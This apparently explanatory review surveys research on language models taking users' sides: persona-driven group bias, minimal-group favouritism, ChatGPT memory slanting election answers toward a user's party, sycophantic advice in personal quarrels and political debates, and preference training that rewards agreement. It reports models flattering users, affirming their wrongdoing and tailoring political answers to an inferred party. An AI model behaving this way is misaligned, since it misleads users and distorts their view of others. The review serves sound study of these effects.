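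Obedience is a weaker explanation for the opinions that the prompts didn't mention. The only issues in the political prompts were government services and the market, yet the prompts also changed the models' answers about marijuana, abortion and homosexuality. Each half of the prompt, the party label and the description of government, produced the same pattern alone, but much more weakly. The models had evidently learned that certain opinions go together, so prompting them with one was enough to change their answers on others. An assistant could likewise infer a requester's views on abortion from the requester's party.

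*Persona Setting Pitfall* tested gender with only the prompt "Suppose you are a man" or "Suppose you are a woman", and supplied no beliefs. The statements were hostile generalisations, such as that women are too easily offended or that most men harass women once they have power over them. When told to suppose it was a man, GPT-4o agreed 0.50 points more with the hostile statements about women and 0.74 points less with those about men. When told to suppose it was a woman, it agreed 0.52 points more with the hostile statements about men.

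Neither prompt told the model to be hostile, so the hostility must have come from the model's associations about how men and women regard each other. The effect was modest, since GPT-4o in the role of a man still rejected the hostile statements about women at −2.08 out of −3. Loyalty to the assigned group doesn't explain all the results, because GPT-4o in the role of a woman also agreed slightly more (0.15 points) with these statements.

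A persona can even make a model worse at a task. *Bias Runs Deep* (2023) tested models on reasoning questions while they played roles irrelevant to the questions. Their scores averaged 33% lower when they played a physically disabled person than when they played an able-bodied one. The models were told to adopt an identity and answer correctly, so the lower scores came from a stereotype that they attached to the identity.

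#### Partisan personas and persuasive messages

A more recent experiment found a stereotype of this kind in politics. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) told six small open-weight models that they were a typical social media user, a left-leaning one or a right-leaning one. The models then rated how likely they were to endorse a text, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 5 (extremely likely). The texts were 7,730 tweets about the war in Ukraine and 3,532 passages from news articles. Half of each set used one of four persuasion techniques: slogans, name-calling, loaded language, or appeals to fear and prejudice.

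| Text | Typical user | Left-leaning | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets without a technique | 2.92 | 3.36 | 3.43 |
| Tweets with a technique | 2.10 | 2.41 | 3.43 |
| News without a technique | 3.18 | 3.15 | 3.39 |
| News with a technique | 3.05 | 3.04 | 3.55 |

The two partisan personas rated plain tweets almost identically but differed by a full point on persuasive ones. The left-leaning persona rated the persuasive tweets lower than the plain ones, as the typical user did, while the right-leaning persona was equally willing to endorse both. In the news passages, the gap between left and right grew from 0.24 to about 0.5 and was widest on subjects such as border security and immigration arrests.

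The prompt did not say that right-leaning users like slogans and insults. Antelmi and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that the models may have learned to associate such language with the right. But they did not sort the tweets by the side each one supported. If more of the loaded tweets expressed right-wing positions, the right-leaning persona would have endorsed them for their content. The experiment shows that partisan personas react differently to the same texts, but it can't show how much of the difference is due to loyalty to a side.

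### Judging facts and evidence in character

Role-play is a less convincing explanation for group bias when a question has a correct answer. In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) assigned GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B the biographies of invented Americans and asked them questions from standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Each model first answered alone, then answered again after seeing answers from two other characters, one with a biography similar to its own and one with a very different one.

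The main analysis used only questions that the model had got right by itself, and in the basic version both characters gave wrong answers. The researchers defined a "tribe coefficient":

tribe coefficient = rate of adopting the similar character's wrong answer − rate of adopting the different character's wrong answer

If a model switched to the similar character's answer 25% of the time and to the other character's answer 10% of the time, the coefficient would be 15 percentage points. The coefficient was positive for all three models and grew as the two biographies became less alike. It fell close to zero when the researchers removed the biographies but kept the answers. In another version, the dissimilar character gave the correct answer, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 largely ignored that answer.

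Lei and colleagues also found that GPT-4o favoured the similar character more in subjects where it was less accurate, with a correlation of −0.70 across 57 subjects. They interpret this as the model relying on identity when reasoning becomes difficult. A simpler possible explanation is that a model seldom changes its answer for anyone on easy questions, so the difference between the two rates has to be small there.

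The objection applies less to this experiment than to the questionnaires. The biographies contain no instruction to trust similar people, and abandoning a correct answer is poor performance in almost any role. Still, a model might treat similarity as a sign of relevant knowledge, or use the biographies because their inclusion suggests that they matter. The groups also consisted only of people with similar or different lives, with no rivalry between them. A closer test would be whether a Republican character rejects a correct answer from a Democrat.

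#### Motivated reasoning without a persona

People often judge evidence by whether it supports the conclusion they want, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, tested whether models do this without a persona. They gave ten models the materials from four American studies with 8,558 participants. In one study, about an energy law, participants who were told they would later have to justify their party affiliation moved closer to their party's position, while those who expected to justify their opinion of the law did not.

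The researchers ranked the experimental conditions by the opinions they produced and compared each model's ranking with the human one. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. GPT-4o mini reached 0.53 on the energy law but averaged only 0.24 over the four studies, and o3-mini averaged 0.17. Only those two and Qwen2.5-7B were included in all four comparisons, because the other models declined to give an opinion too often.

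A weak response to that instruction is unsurprising, because a model without a party has no affiliation to justify. Pate and colleagues contrast their results with work by Dash and colleagues (2025), in which assigning models traits such as a political affiliation or a gender biased them in ways that resembled human motivated reasoning. This suggests that a model needs an assigned identity to show this kind of bias, but the two studies used different tasks, so the comparison is imperfect. When Pate and colleagues gave some models demographic profiles for the study on fracking and nanotechnology, the models still did not reproduce the human pattern.

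### Groups that mean nothing

Researchers can remove the stereotypes by using groups that are only arbitrary labels. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) describes the usual form of this "minimal-group" experiment. Researchers randomly assign participants to Group A or Group B, then ask them to divide resources between a member of each group, knowing only which group each member belongs to. People tend to give more to their own group. A model assigned to "Group Blue" has no Blue opinions to imitate, so any favouritism can't come from playing a familiar character.

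Any favoritism a model shows toward its assigned group could come from having read about the famous original experiment. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested this on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B by naming the study in some prompts. The most notable result was how often the model refused to divide anything by group. With groups named after the painters Klee and Kandinsky, as in the original research, naming the study raised refusals from 14.4% to 23.8%. With invented groups chosen by coin flip, it lowered them from 19.4% to 10.0%, perhaps because the name identified the task as a harmless exercise.

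When gpt-oss-120B did answer, it showed modest favouritism. It was far more willing to divide by group after the researchers gave it an agreeable or disagreeable personality, although neither personality was related to the groups. A persona may therefore weaken a model's reluctance to discriminate as well as give it opinions.

Another way to avoid role-play is to give a model an identity that is true. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) tells a model which family of language models it belongs to, then tests how readily it accepts a wrong answer from peers that are either all from its own family or all GPT models. The study also includes meaningless blue and green groups, and swapping the colours changed the results by less than 1%.

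#### When favouritism has a price

Chen (2026) ran the most extensive minimal-group experiment in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, with fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models. Eight copies of a model formed two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. Each copy divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Favouritism is the in-group member's points minus the out-group member's, so a 7–3 split scores 4.

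In the usual version of this task, the model can't keep any points, so it gives up nothing by favouring its own group. Chen compared this with a version in which the model could keep as many points as it liked. To measure the effect of the label, Chen subtracted the favouritism shown when the labels were hidden. For GPT-4.1 mini, the label effect was 6.23 points when the model couldn't keep points and 1.84 when it could. All twelve models with a label effect above 3 points in the usual version showed a much smaller one when they could keep points.

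Part of that drop is arithmetic, because a model that keeps four points has only six left to divide and can't score more than 6. But in a separate check, models that could keep points also divided the rest almost evenly instead of giving it all to one side. Deleting only the sentence "you receive nothing either way" cut the share of all-or-nothing splits from more than half to a quarter. Much of the favouritism was therefore a response to how the task was presented.

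Chen then replaced the real history of each group with ten scripted rounds. In one script each group favoured itself, in another everyone shared equally, and in a third the model's own group favoured its rivals. The last three columns of the table show the favouritism that followed when the models could keep points. The labels were hidden at that stage, so the models had to work out each candidate's group from the record.

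| Model | Label effect, giving free | Label effect, giving costly | Groups favoured themselves | Everyone shared equally | Own group favoured rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 |

All eighteen models gave more to the other group after seeing their own group do so. This is hard to explain if the models have a built-in loyalty to their own group, or if they were reciting the textbook result, which is favouritism toward one's own group. Chen concludes that the models conform to the behaviour they have observed. Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity toward the other group much more than favouritism toward its own.

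An individual's record sometimes outweighed the group's. In another script, the in-group candidate had been stingy to the model and the out-group candidate had been generous. Eleven of the OpenAI models favoured the out-group candidate, and the four smallest favoured the in-group candidate.

The obedience objection still applies in a weaker form. No prompt told the models to copy their group, but ten rounds of consistent behaviour may work as an unstated instruction. The size of the effects also depended on the prompt's wording. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose removed the effect of history on GPT-4.1 mini, but the effect persisted in the nine stronger models under every wording.

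The version in which the model loses nothing by giving is probably the closer comparison to an assistant answering a supporter, since the assistant loses nothing by praising the supporter's club. In that version, a meaningless label alone produced strong favouritism in most of the OpenAI models Chen tested, but it had no effect on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 or Claude Opus 5.5. However, the label belonged to the model, and no minimal-group experiment appears to have given it to the requester instead. A user could say "I'm in Group Blue" and ask the assistant to divide points between a Blue and a Gold stranger, which would test side-taking without politics, stereotypes or an assigned role affecting the result.

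## Studies of real users

Researchers invented most of the requesters in the experiments so far by giving the model a written label or biography. Real users seldom introduce themselves like that, but an assistant may have months of their past conversations to draw on. When researchers tested ChatGPT in people's own accounts, this stored information moved its election answers toward the user's party, but only very slightly on average. The effect of such a shift on readers is less clear, because most experiments on readers used chatbots that researchers had told to agree with the user, and the best-known ones concern personal quarrels.

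### What ChatGPT stores about its users

The Columbia Journalism Review describes an analysis of 2,050 memory entries from 80 people who used ChatGPT with GPT-4o, an older model. ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries without being asked. About 28% of entries contained information that European privacy law treats as sensitive. That category includes health as well as political opinions, religious beliefs and ethnic origin, so the figure doesn't show how many entries revealed the user's party or faith.

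OpenAI has since extended the feature. *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (Axios, May 2026) reported that the default model would draw more on past chats, uploaded files and, if the user has connected it, Gmail. A month later, *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* (Caswell, 2026) described an upgrade called "Dreaming", which builds a profile that can include things the user never typed. A "memory sources" control shows some of the context behind an answer, but OpenAI admits that users can't see the whole profile, so they may not be able to find out whether it identifies them as Republican, for example.

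A user profile built from months of questions about recipes, job applications and the news is hard to simulate. Hagar gave models a one-line memory about the user's party, and *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* used two politically oriented personas and a neutral one. Neither method reproduces such a profile.

### An audit of ChatGPT before the 2026 midterms

The most realistic test of side-taking so far is the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a field audit from Princeton University. Between October 31 and November 3, 2026, the last days before the US midterm elections, the researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all of which had competitive Senate races. The participants first reported their party, ideology, feelings toward each party and voting intention. The researchers did not give ChatGPT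 these answers, so its only possible source of information about a participant's politics was that person's earlier conversations.

Each participant then installed a browser extension that put a set of questions to ChatGPT through their own account. Political scientists had chosen the questions, which were of four kinds:

- where a state's Senate candidates stood on an issue such as corporate corruption
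- the Trump administration's record, including the effects of the tariffs
- voting advice, in which the user named a priority such as the cost of living and asked whom to vote for
- local election news, such as a Trump rally in Port Huron

The extension sent every question four times, twice with memory on and twice with memory off. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). Both models received the four answers to a question together, in random order, with no indication of which had used memory.

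#### Why each account was compared with itself

Switching memory off within one account keeps the person, the state and the question the same, so a consistent change in the answers should come from the memory setting. Any partisan bias in the judges should also largely cancel out. Comparing Democrats' answers with Republicans' could have picked up many differences besides memory. For instance, people in Texas and Ohio were asking about different candidates, and Democrats and Republicans may not have been spread evenly across the states.

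The repeated answers made it possible to subtract the ordinary variation between ChatGPT's replies to the same question:

memory effect = average gap between memory-on and memory-off answers − gap between the two memory-off answers

Suppose one participant's answers score 0 and −0.5 with memory off, and −1 and −1.5 with memory on. Comparing each memory-off answer with each memory-on answer gives gaps of 1, 0.5, 1.5 and 1, which average 1. The two memory-off answers differ from each other by 0.5, and subtracting this from the average gap gives a memory effect of 0.5.

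This number does not measure the direction of the change. If the memory-off answers both scored 0 and the memory-on answers scored +1 and −1, the memory effect would be 1, even though the average stayed at 0. Memory could produce that result just by making ChatGPT's answers more variable. To test for side-taking, the researchers also measured whether answers moved toward the participant's own party when memory was on.

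#### What the audit found

Both measures showed an effect. The gap between answers with and without memory was 0.12 standard deviations larger than the gap between two answers without it, or roughly 0.1 points on the judges' scale. Answers with memory moved 0.10 standard deviations toward the participant's own party, or about 0.08 points. The evidence is strong that memory changed the slant (p < 0.001), but weaker that it favoured the user's party (p < 0.05). The Algorithms+Elections Project warns that its figures are preliminary and may change.

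If the shift was equally large for Democrats and Republicans, memory moved their answers apart by about 0.17 points, or 3% of the scale. In Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' experiment with simulated biographies, liberals and conservatives received answers 15% to 37% of the scale apart. The questions and scales were different, but there is also good reason to expect a smaller average difference in real accounts, since many users may never have told ChatGPT anything that reveals their politics. If only one account in five contained such information, for example, and the others showed no shift, answers in that fifth would have shifted by about 0.4 points.

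The researchers' two published examples are far from typical. A Republican in Ohio who cared most about prescription drug costs asked whom to vote for in the Senate race. The answer scored −1.5 with memory off and a more balanced 0 with it on. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got a neutral answer with memory off. With memory on, the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and scored −3.

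The judges found only two such recommendations in 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Both came with memory on, but that would happen by chance a quarter of the time if recommendations were equally likely with memory on or off.

Memory changed the slant most on questions about the news, where users were asking for information rather than an opinion. The researchers found no substantial difference in tone or sources, so they think the slant came from what the answers emphasised. Hagar, however, found that an explicit Republican memory changed which publishers some models cited. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026) reports that answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

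#### What the memory switch leaves out

The audit shows that something in the stored information moved answers toward the user's party, but not what it was. ChatGPT may have inferred the user's party and adjusted to it, or it may have responded to an interest that is more common among that party's supporters. For example, a user who has often asked about solar panels might get an answer on the tariffs that focuses on their price, and a judge might score that answer as slightly favourable to the Democrats. The user gets a more partisan answer in both cases, but the assistant is reacting to the user's party only in the first.

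Even with memory off, ChatGPT often has access to the user's full name, approximate location and information about how they use the service. Any adjustment to these would appear in all four answers and cancel out, so the audit could understate total personalization.

Researchers sent questions through the participants' real ChatGPT accounts, but the participants did not choose the questions. Partisans asking their own questions might have picked different subjects or used loaded terms that also affect a model's answers. The participants had agreed to this arrangement and could hide any part of an answer before sharing it, so they may not be typical of ChatGPT users.

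Even a small average shift could matter if it reaches enough people. In surveys cited by the Algorithms+Elections Project, between 8% and 40% of US adults said they had used AI for election information, depending on how the question was worded. But a slant of 0.08 points may be too slight to affect any reader, and the audit did not test whether the answers changed anyone's mind.

### Two weeks of conversations with 38 students

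*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, a study by researchers at Penn State and MIT, gives a better idea of which kinds of stored information matter. For two weeks, 38 students at 11 US colleges used a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini for whatever they would normally ask an assistant, sending an average of 90 messages each. Seventeen were liberal, ten moderate and eleven conservative. The researchers then gave these conversations to several models and tested how the models' answers changed.

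#### Agreement in personal advice

The first test used ten everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In all ten, the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong. Each question ended with some version of "Was I wrong?", and an answer counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o classified the answers, and its labels matched the majority of three human raters 81.5% of the time.

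Each model answered under three conditions: with no context, with a student's full conversation history, and with a short memory profile that a model had extracted from that history. The last two columns give the change in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with the user's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
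| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

A few lines of memory had a much larger effect on three of the models than the conversations they summarised. The researchers point out that this may be because the profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer. Fu and colleagues' prompts had the same weakness. The products' own memory systems may use different instructions, but the researchers could not test those systems because developers don't make them available outside the products.

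Some of the increase had nothing to do with the user. When the researchers filled the context with unrelated, computer-generated conversations, sycophantic answers rose by 5 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. For GPT-4.1 Mini, this was as large as the effect of the students' own conversations. The Llama figures are less reliable because the researchers had to exclude gibberish responses, which the model produced with 38% of the students' conversations and 55% of the computer-generated ones.

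The students' politics and gender did not significantly affect how much agreement increased. This part of the study therefore shows models becoming more lenient toward users in general rather than siding with their group.

#### Mirroring of political views

The second test comes closer to measuring side-taking. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini explained one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten subjects, including abortion, immigration and taxes. They explained each policy once without context and once with a student's conversations as context. The students then rated, from 1 to 4, how similar each explanation was to their own views. The test did not include memory profiles, which had mattered most for personal advice.

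Adding the conversations made no significant difference on average. Claude's explanations moved 0.18 points closer to the student's views and GPT-4.1 Mini's moved 0.04 points further away, both well within what chance could produce.

The result depended on whether the model could work out the student's politics. When the researchers asked each model to describe the student's political views, 71% of students rated GPT-4.1 Mini's description at least somewhat accurate, compared with 45% for Claude's. Explanations matched the student's views better when the description was very accurate than when the model had declined to guess, by about 0.4 points for Claude and 0.24 for GPT-4.1 Mini. This fits the idea that the average in the Princeton audit is small because many accounts don't reveal the user's politics.

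The association does not prove that a correct guess caused the mirroring. The same students rated both the description and the explanations, so those who rate everything generously would make the two ratings appear related. Students whose views were easy to guess may also have differed from the others in ways that affected their ratings.

Nearly half of the pairs of explanations (48%) received different ratings with and without context. This figure may overstate how often context changes a model's politics, because a model asked twice for "one policy" on taxes may choose two different policies. The Princeton audit measured this ordinary variation, but here the students did not rate a second explanation without context, so it can't be subtracted from the 48%.

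Penn State's *AI-powered chatbots can become too agreeable over time, researchers report* warns that mirroring can spread misinformation and distort a user's view of reality. These concerns are reasonable, but the study did not measure whether the political explanations were accurate or how they affected the students.

### What agreement does to people in a quarrel

The most prominent research on the effects of sycophancy concerns disputes between individuals. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., Science, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants, a single interaction with a sycophantic AI made people surer that they were right and less willing to repair the conflict.

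*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, describes two experiments with a total of 1,604 participants. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read one AI response, which either affirmed what they had done or agreed with the human consensus that they were in the wrong. In the second, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with an AI over eight rounds.

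| On a scale from 1 to 7 | Imagined dispute | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

The figures are differences between people who got the sycophantic AI and people who got the other one. The effects were smaller for real conflicts, perhaps because people already had firm opinions about them and the AI had only their account. But a full-point difference after one conversation is large.

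The AI's answers suggest how this happens. The sycophantic AI was significantly less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view. It also rarely told users outright that they were right. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* gives the example of a user who had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model replied that the user's actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship. Participants rated the sycophantic and non-sycophantic AIs as equally objective.

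These experiments compared a sycophantic AI with one set up not to endorse the user's behaviour, without a comparison group that used no AI. Part of the difference may therefore come from the non-sycophantic AI persuading people that they were wrong. The results show that a more critical assistant would leave people more willing to apologise, but not that consulting a sycophantic one makes them less willing than if they had asked nobody.

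#### From quarrels to rival groups

Much of this research concerns quarrels between individuals and can't be applied directly to rivalries between groups. When a user describes a fight with a flatmate, the assistant has only the user's account. If that account is one-sided, an answer that favours the user may be a fair response to it. When a user asks about the war in Ukraine or a Senate race, the assistant has other sources, so relying on the user's version is harder to justify.

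The outcome that Cheng and colleagues measured also has no obvious equivalent in partisan disputes. A person can apologise to a flatmate, but a Democrat has no particular Republican to apologise to. The nearest equivalents might be warmth toward the other party's voters, willingness to talk to them or support for a compromise. An assistant's effect on these could be smaller, because partisans have already heard their side's arguments many times, so an assistant has less to add. It could also be larger, because partisans may have more at stake if giving way feels like disloyalty to people they care about.

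The users in these experiments had also described what they did and wanted to know whether it was acceptable. The results don't show how people react to an answer that favours them only because of their group.

The way an answer can mislead may well carry over from personal disputes to political ones. Leaving out the other side's perspective misleads in the same way whether that side is a flatmate or a political party, and readers who can't tell a flattering answer from an objective one about their own lives are unlikely to do better with a summary of a tariff dispute.

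### Sycophantic chatbots and political opinions

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested both points on political issues. Their three experiments involved 3,285 people in the United States, with similar numbers of Democrats and Republicans.

In the first experiment described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,083 people had a short conversation with GPT-4o. The researchers told the chatbot to affirm each participant's view of gun control in one group and to question it in another. A third group discussed gun control with the chatbot, which had no special instructions, and a control group talked to it about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5, and the topics were abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

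Talking with the sycophantic chatbots made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, while talking with the disagreeable ones had the opposite effect. People regarded the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. This is more worrying than equal ratings would have been, because it means partisans may reject an answer as biased when it describes their opponents' views.

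The third experiment tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Some versions of the sycophantic chatbot gave facts that supported the participant's opinion, and others validated the opinion without giving facts. The one-sided facts mainly accounted for opinions becoming more extreme and certain, while the validation mainly accounted for people's enjoyment of the conversation. An assistant that drops the compliments but still selects facts for the user's side would therefore still influence opinions. ChatGPT's answers in the Princeton audit showed a much smaller difference of the same kind, in emphasis but not noticeably in tone.

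The chatbots without special instructions, which are the closest to what people use, had no effect on political attitudes, according to a summary in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). The experiments show what would happen if an assistant were instructed to agree with partisans, but they are not evidence that ordinary assistants already make people more extreme. The participants had also revealed their opinions on the issue, so the chatbots did not need to guess them from a party or a faith. And more extreme views on gun control are not the same as hostility toward people who disagree.

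### Whether ordinary AI advice pushes people apart

Conlon and Schwardmann compared ordinary AI advice with no advice and found that the AI advice brought people's decisions closer together. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and whether to support a public policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone, after talking with an AI, or after talking with an AI told to be more sycophantic.

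The researchers measured polarization as the gap between the average choices of people who leaned in opposite directions. If those leaning toward generosity gave an average of 60% of their money and the others gave 20%, the gap would be 40 points. If advice changed the averages to 55% and 25%, the gap would fall to 30 points.

The ordinary AI was sycophantic. It gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, and it was more flattering than critical in all 30 tasks. Yet it narrowed the gap between the two sides by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers who predicted the results, 82% expected the gap to widen. The gap probably narrowed because even a lopsided answer contained information or objections that people had not considered. Talking to the AI also made people more accurate on questions with a correct answer.

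The more sycophantic AI narrowed the gap less, but it did not make people significantly more polarized than those who had no advice. Cheng and colleagues and Rathje and colleagues also found that more agreement pushes people further in the direction they already favour. Their studies differ from this one in how people who used an assistant compared with those who had no advice. The findings can still be reconciled, because an assistant can help less than it might and still leave people better informed than if they had not asked.

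It is unclear how far this reassurance extends to disputes between rival groups. Few people have thought much about a portfolio problem in an experiment, so even a biased adviser can tell them something new. A committed partisan who asks about abortion may learn much less from a brief mention of the other side. Some of the 30 decisions involved public policy, but the study did not pit two named groups against each other.

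The studies also differ on how much agreement people want. Participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found that a majority of participants chose sycophantic AI because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic AI less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. People may like an assistant that takes their side but dislike excessive praise.

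None of these experiments used answers like those the Princeton audit found, which were slightly slanted because of the user's history. Researchers could test the effect of such answers by randomly assigning people to see the answers ChatGPT wrote for them with memory on or off, then asking how they feel about the other party's candidates and voters.

### When people think the chatbot is against them

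An assistant's influence also depends on whose side people believe it is on. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested this in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* with 2,144 Americans who held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control is beneficial. ChatGPT, running GPT-4.1, tried to change each person's mind over three rounds while remaining truthful.

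Beforehand, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data was skewed toward sources that favour the opposing party. A stronger version of this warning included a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party, Donald Trump for Democrats or Nancy Pelosi for Republicans. Another group read only that AI models have biases that developers try to correct, and a control group read nothing.

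Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strong warning it fell by 0.86, a 28% reduction in the chatbot's persuasive effect. The milder warning reduced the effect by 23%. The share of people who completely reversed their opinion dropped from 34% to 22%. Both warnings about the opposing party had a larger effect than the general one, so people were reacting to whose side the AI seemed to be on, not just to the idea that it was biased.

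Participants who received the strong warning stayed interested in the conversation. They wrote and argued more, as people tend to when they feel their side is under attack. The reduction did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans, or between people with strong and weak party loyalties.

This is better evidence about group rivalry than the experiments on personal quarrels, because the warning changed only which party ChatGPT appeared to favour. The chatbot still changed many people's minds in every condition, so a reputation for favouring the other party makes an assistant's corrections less effective but not useless. Nobody in the experiment was told that ChatGPT favoured their own party, so it did not test whether an assistant gains influence over people who believe it is on their side.

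## Evidence on where the behaviour comes from

Side-taking could arise in several ways. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a collection of text. Partisans, believers and patriots wrote some of that text, so the model may learn what members of each group tend to say. During preference training, developers reward answers that people rate highly, and people may favour answers that agree with them. A model may also form an internal estimate of who the user is and adapt its answers to that person. These explanations are compatible, since pretraining could create the estimate and later training could teach the model to act on it.

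They still make different predictions, especially about a base model, which has been through pretraining only.

| Cause | User gives only a group label | User states an opinion | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Answers shift toward the group's usual position | Answers shift toward the opinion, as if the same person were still writing | Already shifts |
| Preference training | Answers shift if raters rewarded tailoring to a group | Answers shift strongly toward the opinion | Shifts little or not at all |
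| Estimate of the user | Answers shift, even if the user only hints at the group | Answers also shift on related subjects | No clear prediction |

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge that POLI-SHIFT cannot isolate the cause of the shifts it measured. They suggest that models respond to contested terms because of political associations in the training text, and to a stated ideology because of preference training.

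### What pretraining teaches about groups

A label such as "Republican" can change a model's answer only if the model associates Republicans with a position. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) reviews evidence that models learn such associations from their training text, and uses them to reconstruct how people vote from their sociodemographic profiles. Hu and colleagues' experiment with partisan tweets also showed that a model can learn to praise one party and insult the other from text, without human ratings.

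AI models can infer a user's political alignment without being told. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) tested two widely used models on posts from Debate.org and Reddit. Both reliably identified the writers' alignment, even from posts that were not explicitly political, and combining predictions from several posts by the same person improved accuracy. An assistant with a long record of someone's conversations may have even more evidence to draw on.

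However, what models have learned about each group's beliefs is not enough to explain side-taking. Race strongly predicts party in the United States, so if models only applied the patterns they had learned about voters, they should give Black and White users noticeably different political answers. In POLI-SHIFT, they mostly did not. Later training may have stopped models from acting on racial stereotypes but not from acting on political labels.

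Pretraining also gives no clear reason to expect a reply to agree with the person it answers. In online arguments, a liberal's rebuttal often follows a conservative's comment. A base model is more likely to agree when the prompt looks like a questionnaire the user is filling in, because the most natural continuation is the user's own answer. The model is then imitating the user, which an observer could easily mistake for trying to please them.

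### How raters' preferences enter the reward

Developers usually begin by fine-tuning a base model on example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then works in three steps:

1. People compare different answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer.
2. Developers train a second model, the preference model, to predict those choices and give any answer a score.
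3. The assistant writes new answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to produce answers with higher scores.

If raters choose agreeable answers slightly more often, the preference model learns to score agreement higher. Training the assistant to maximise that score can then turn a mild preference into a habit, even if nobody intends it.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this preference in 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset that Anthropic had used for training. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as whether an answer was truthful or matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices:

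probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B = σ(Σ αᵢφᵢ)

Here φᵢ is 1 if A has more of feature i than B, −1 if it has less and 0 if they are equal. The weight αᵢ measures how much raters like the feature, and σ converts the total into a probability. For example, if two answers differ only in one feature with a weight of 0.24, raters would choose the answer with more of that feature 56% of the time.

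Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters chose. Raters also favoured truthful answers, and no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. The measure combined beliefs users had stated with beliefs they had only implied, because the two were too closely correlated to separate. The analysis is therefore evidence that raters mildly preferred answers that agreed with the user, but it can't show whether they rewarded answers that guessed a user's view from their group.

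Sharma and colleagues also tested the preference model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a correction 95% of the time. The comparison favoured the false answer, because the researchers had selected each persuasive answer from 4,096 attempts, while the correction gave no explanation. When the correction explained the mistake, the model usually scored it higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the false answer higher 45% of the time.

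Optimising for this preference model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the assistant increasingly tailored its feedback to whether users liked a piece of work, and it repeated more of their mistakes. But when the researchers had an earlier Claude model write up to 32 answers and kept the one the preference model scored highest, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured declined. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, which suggests that earlier stages of training had contributed.

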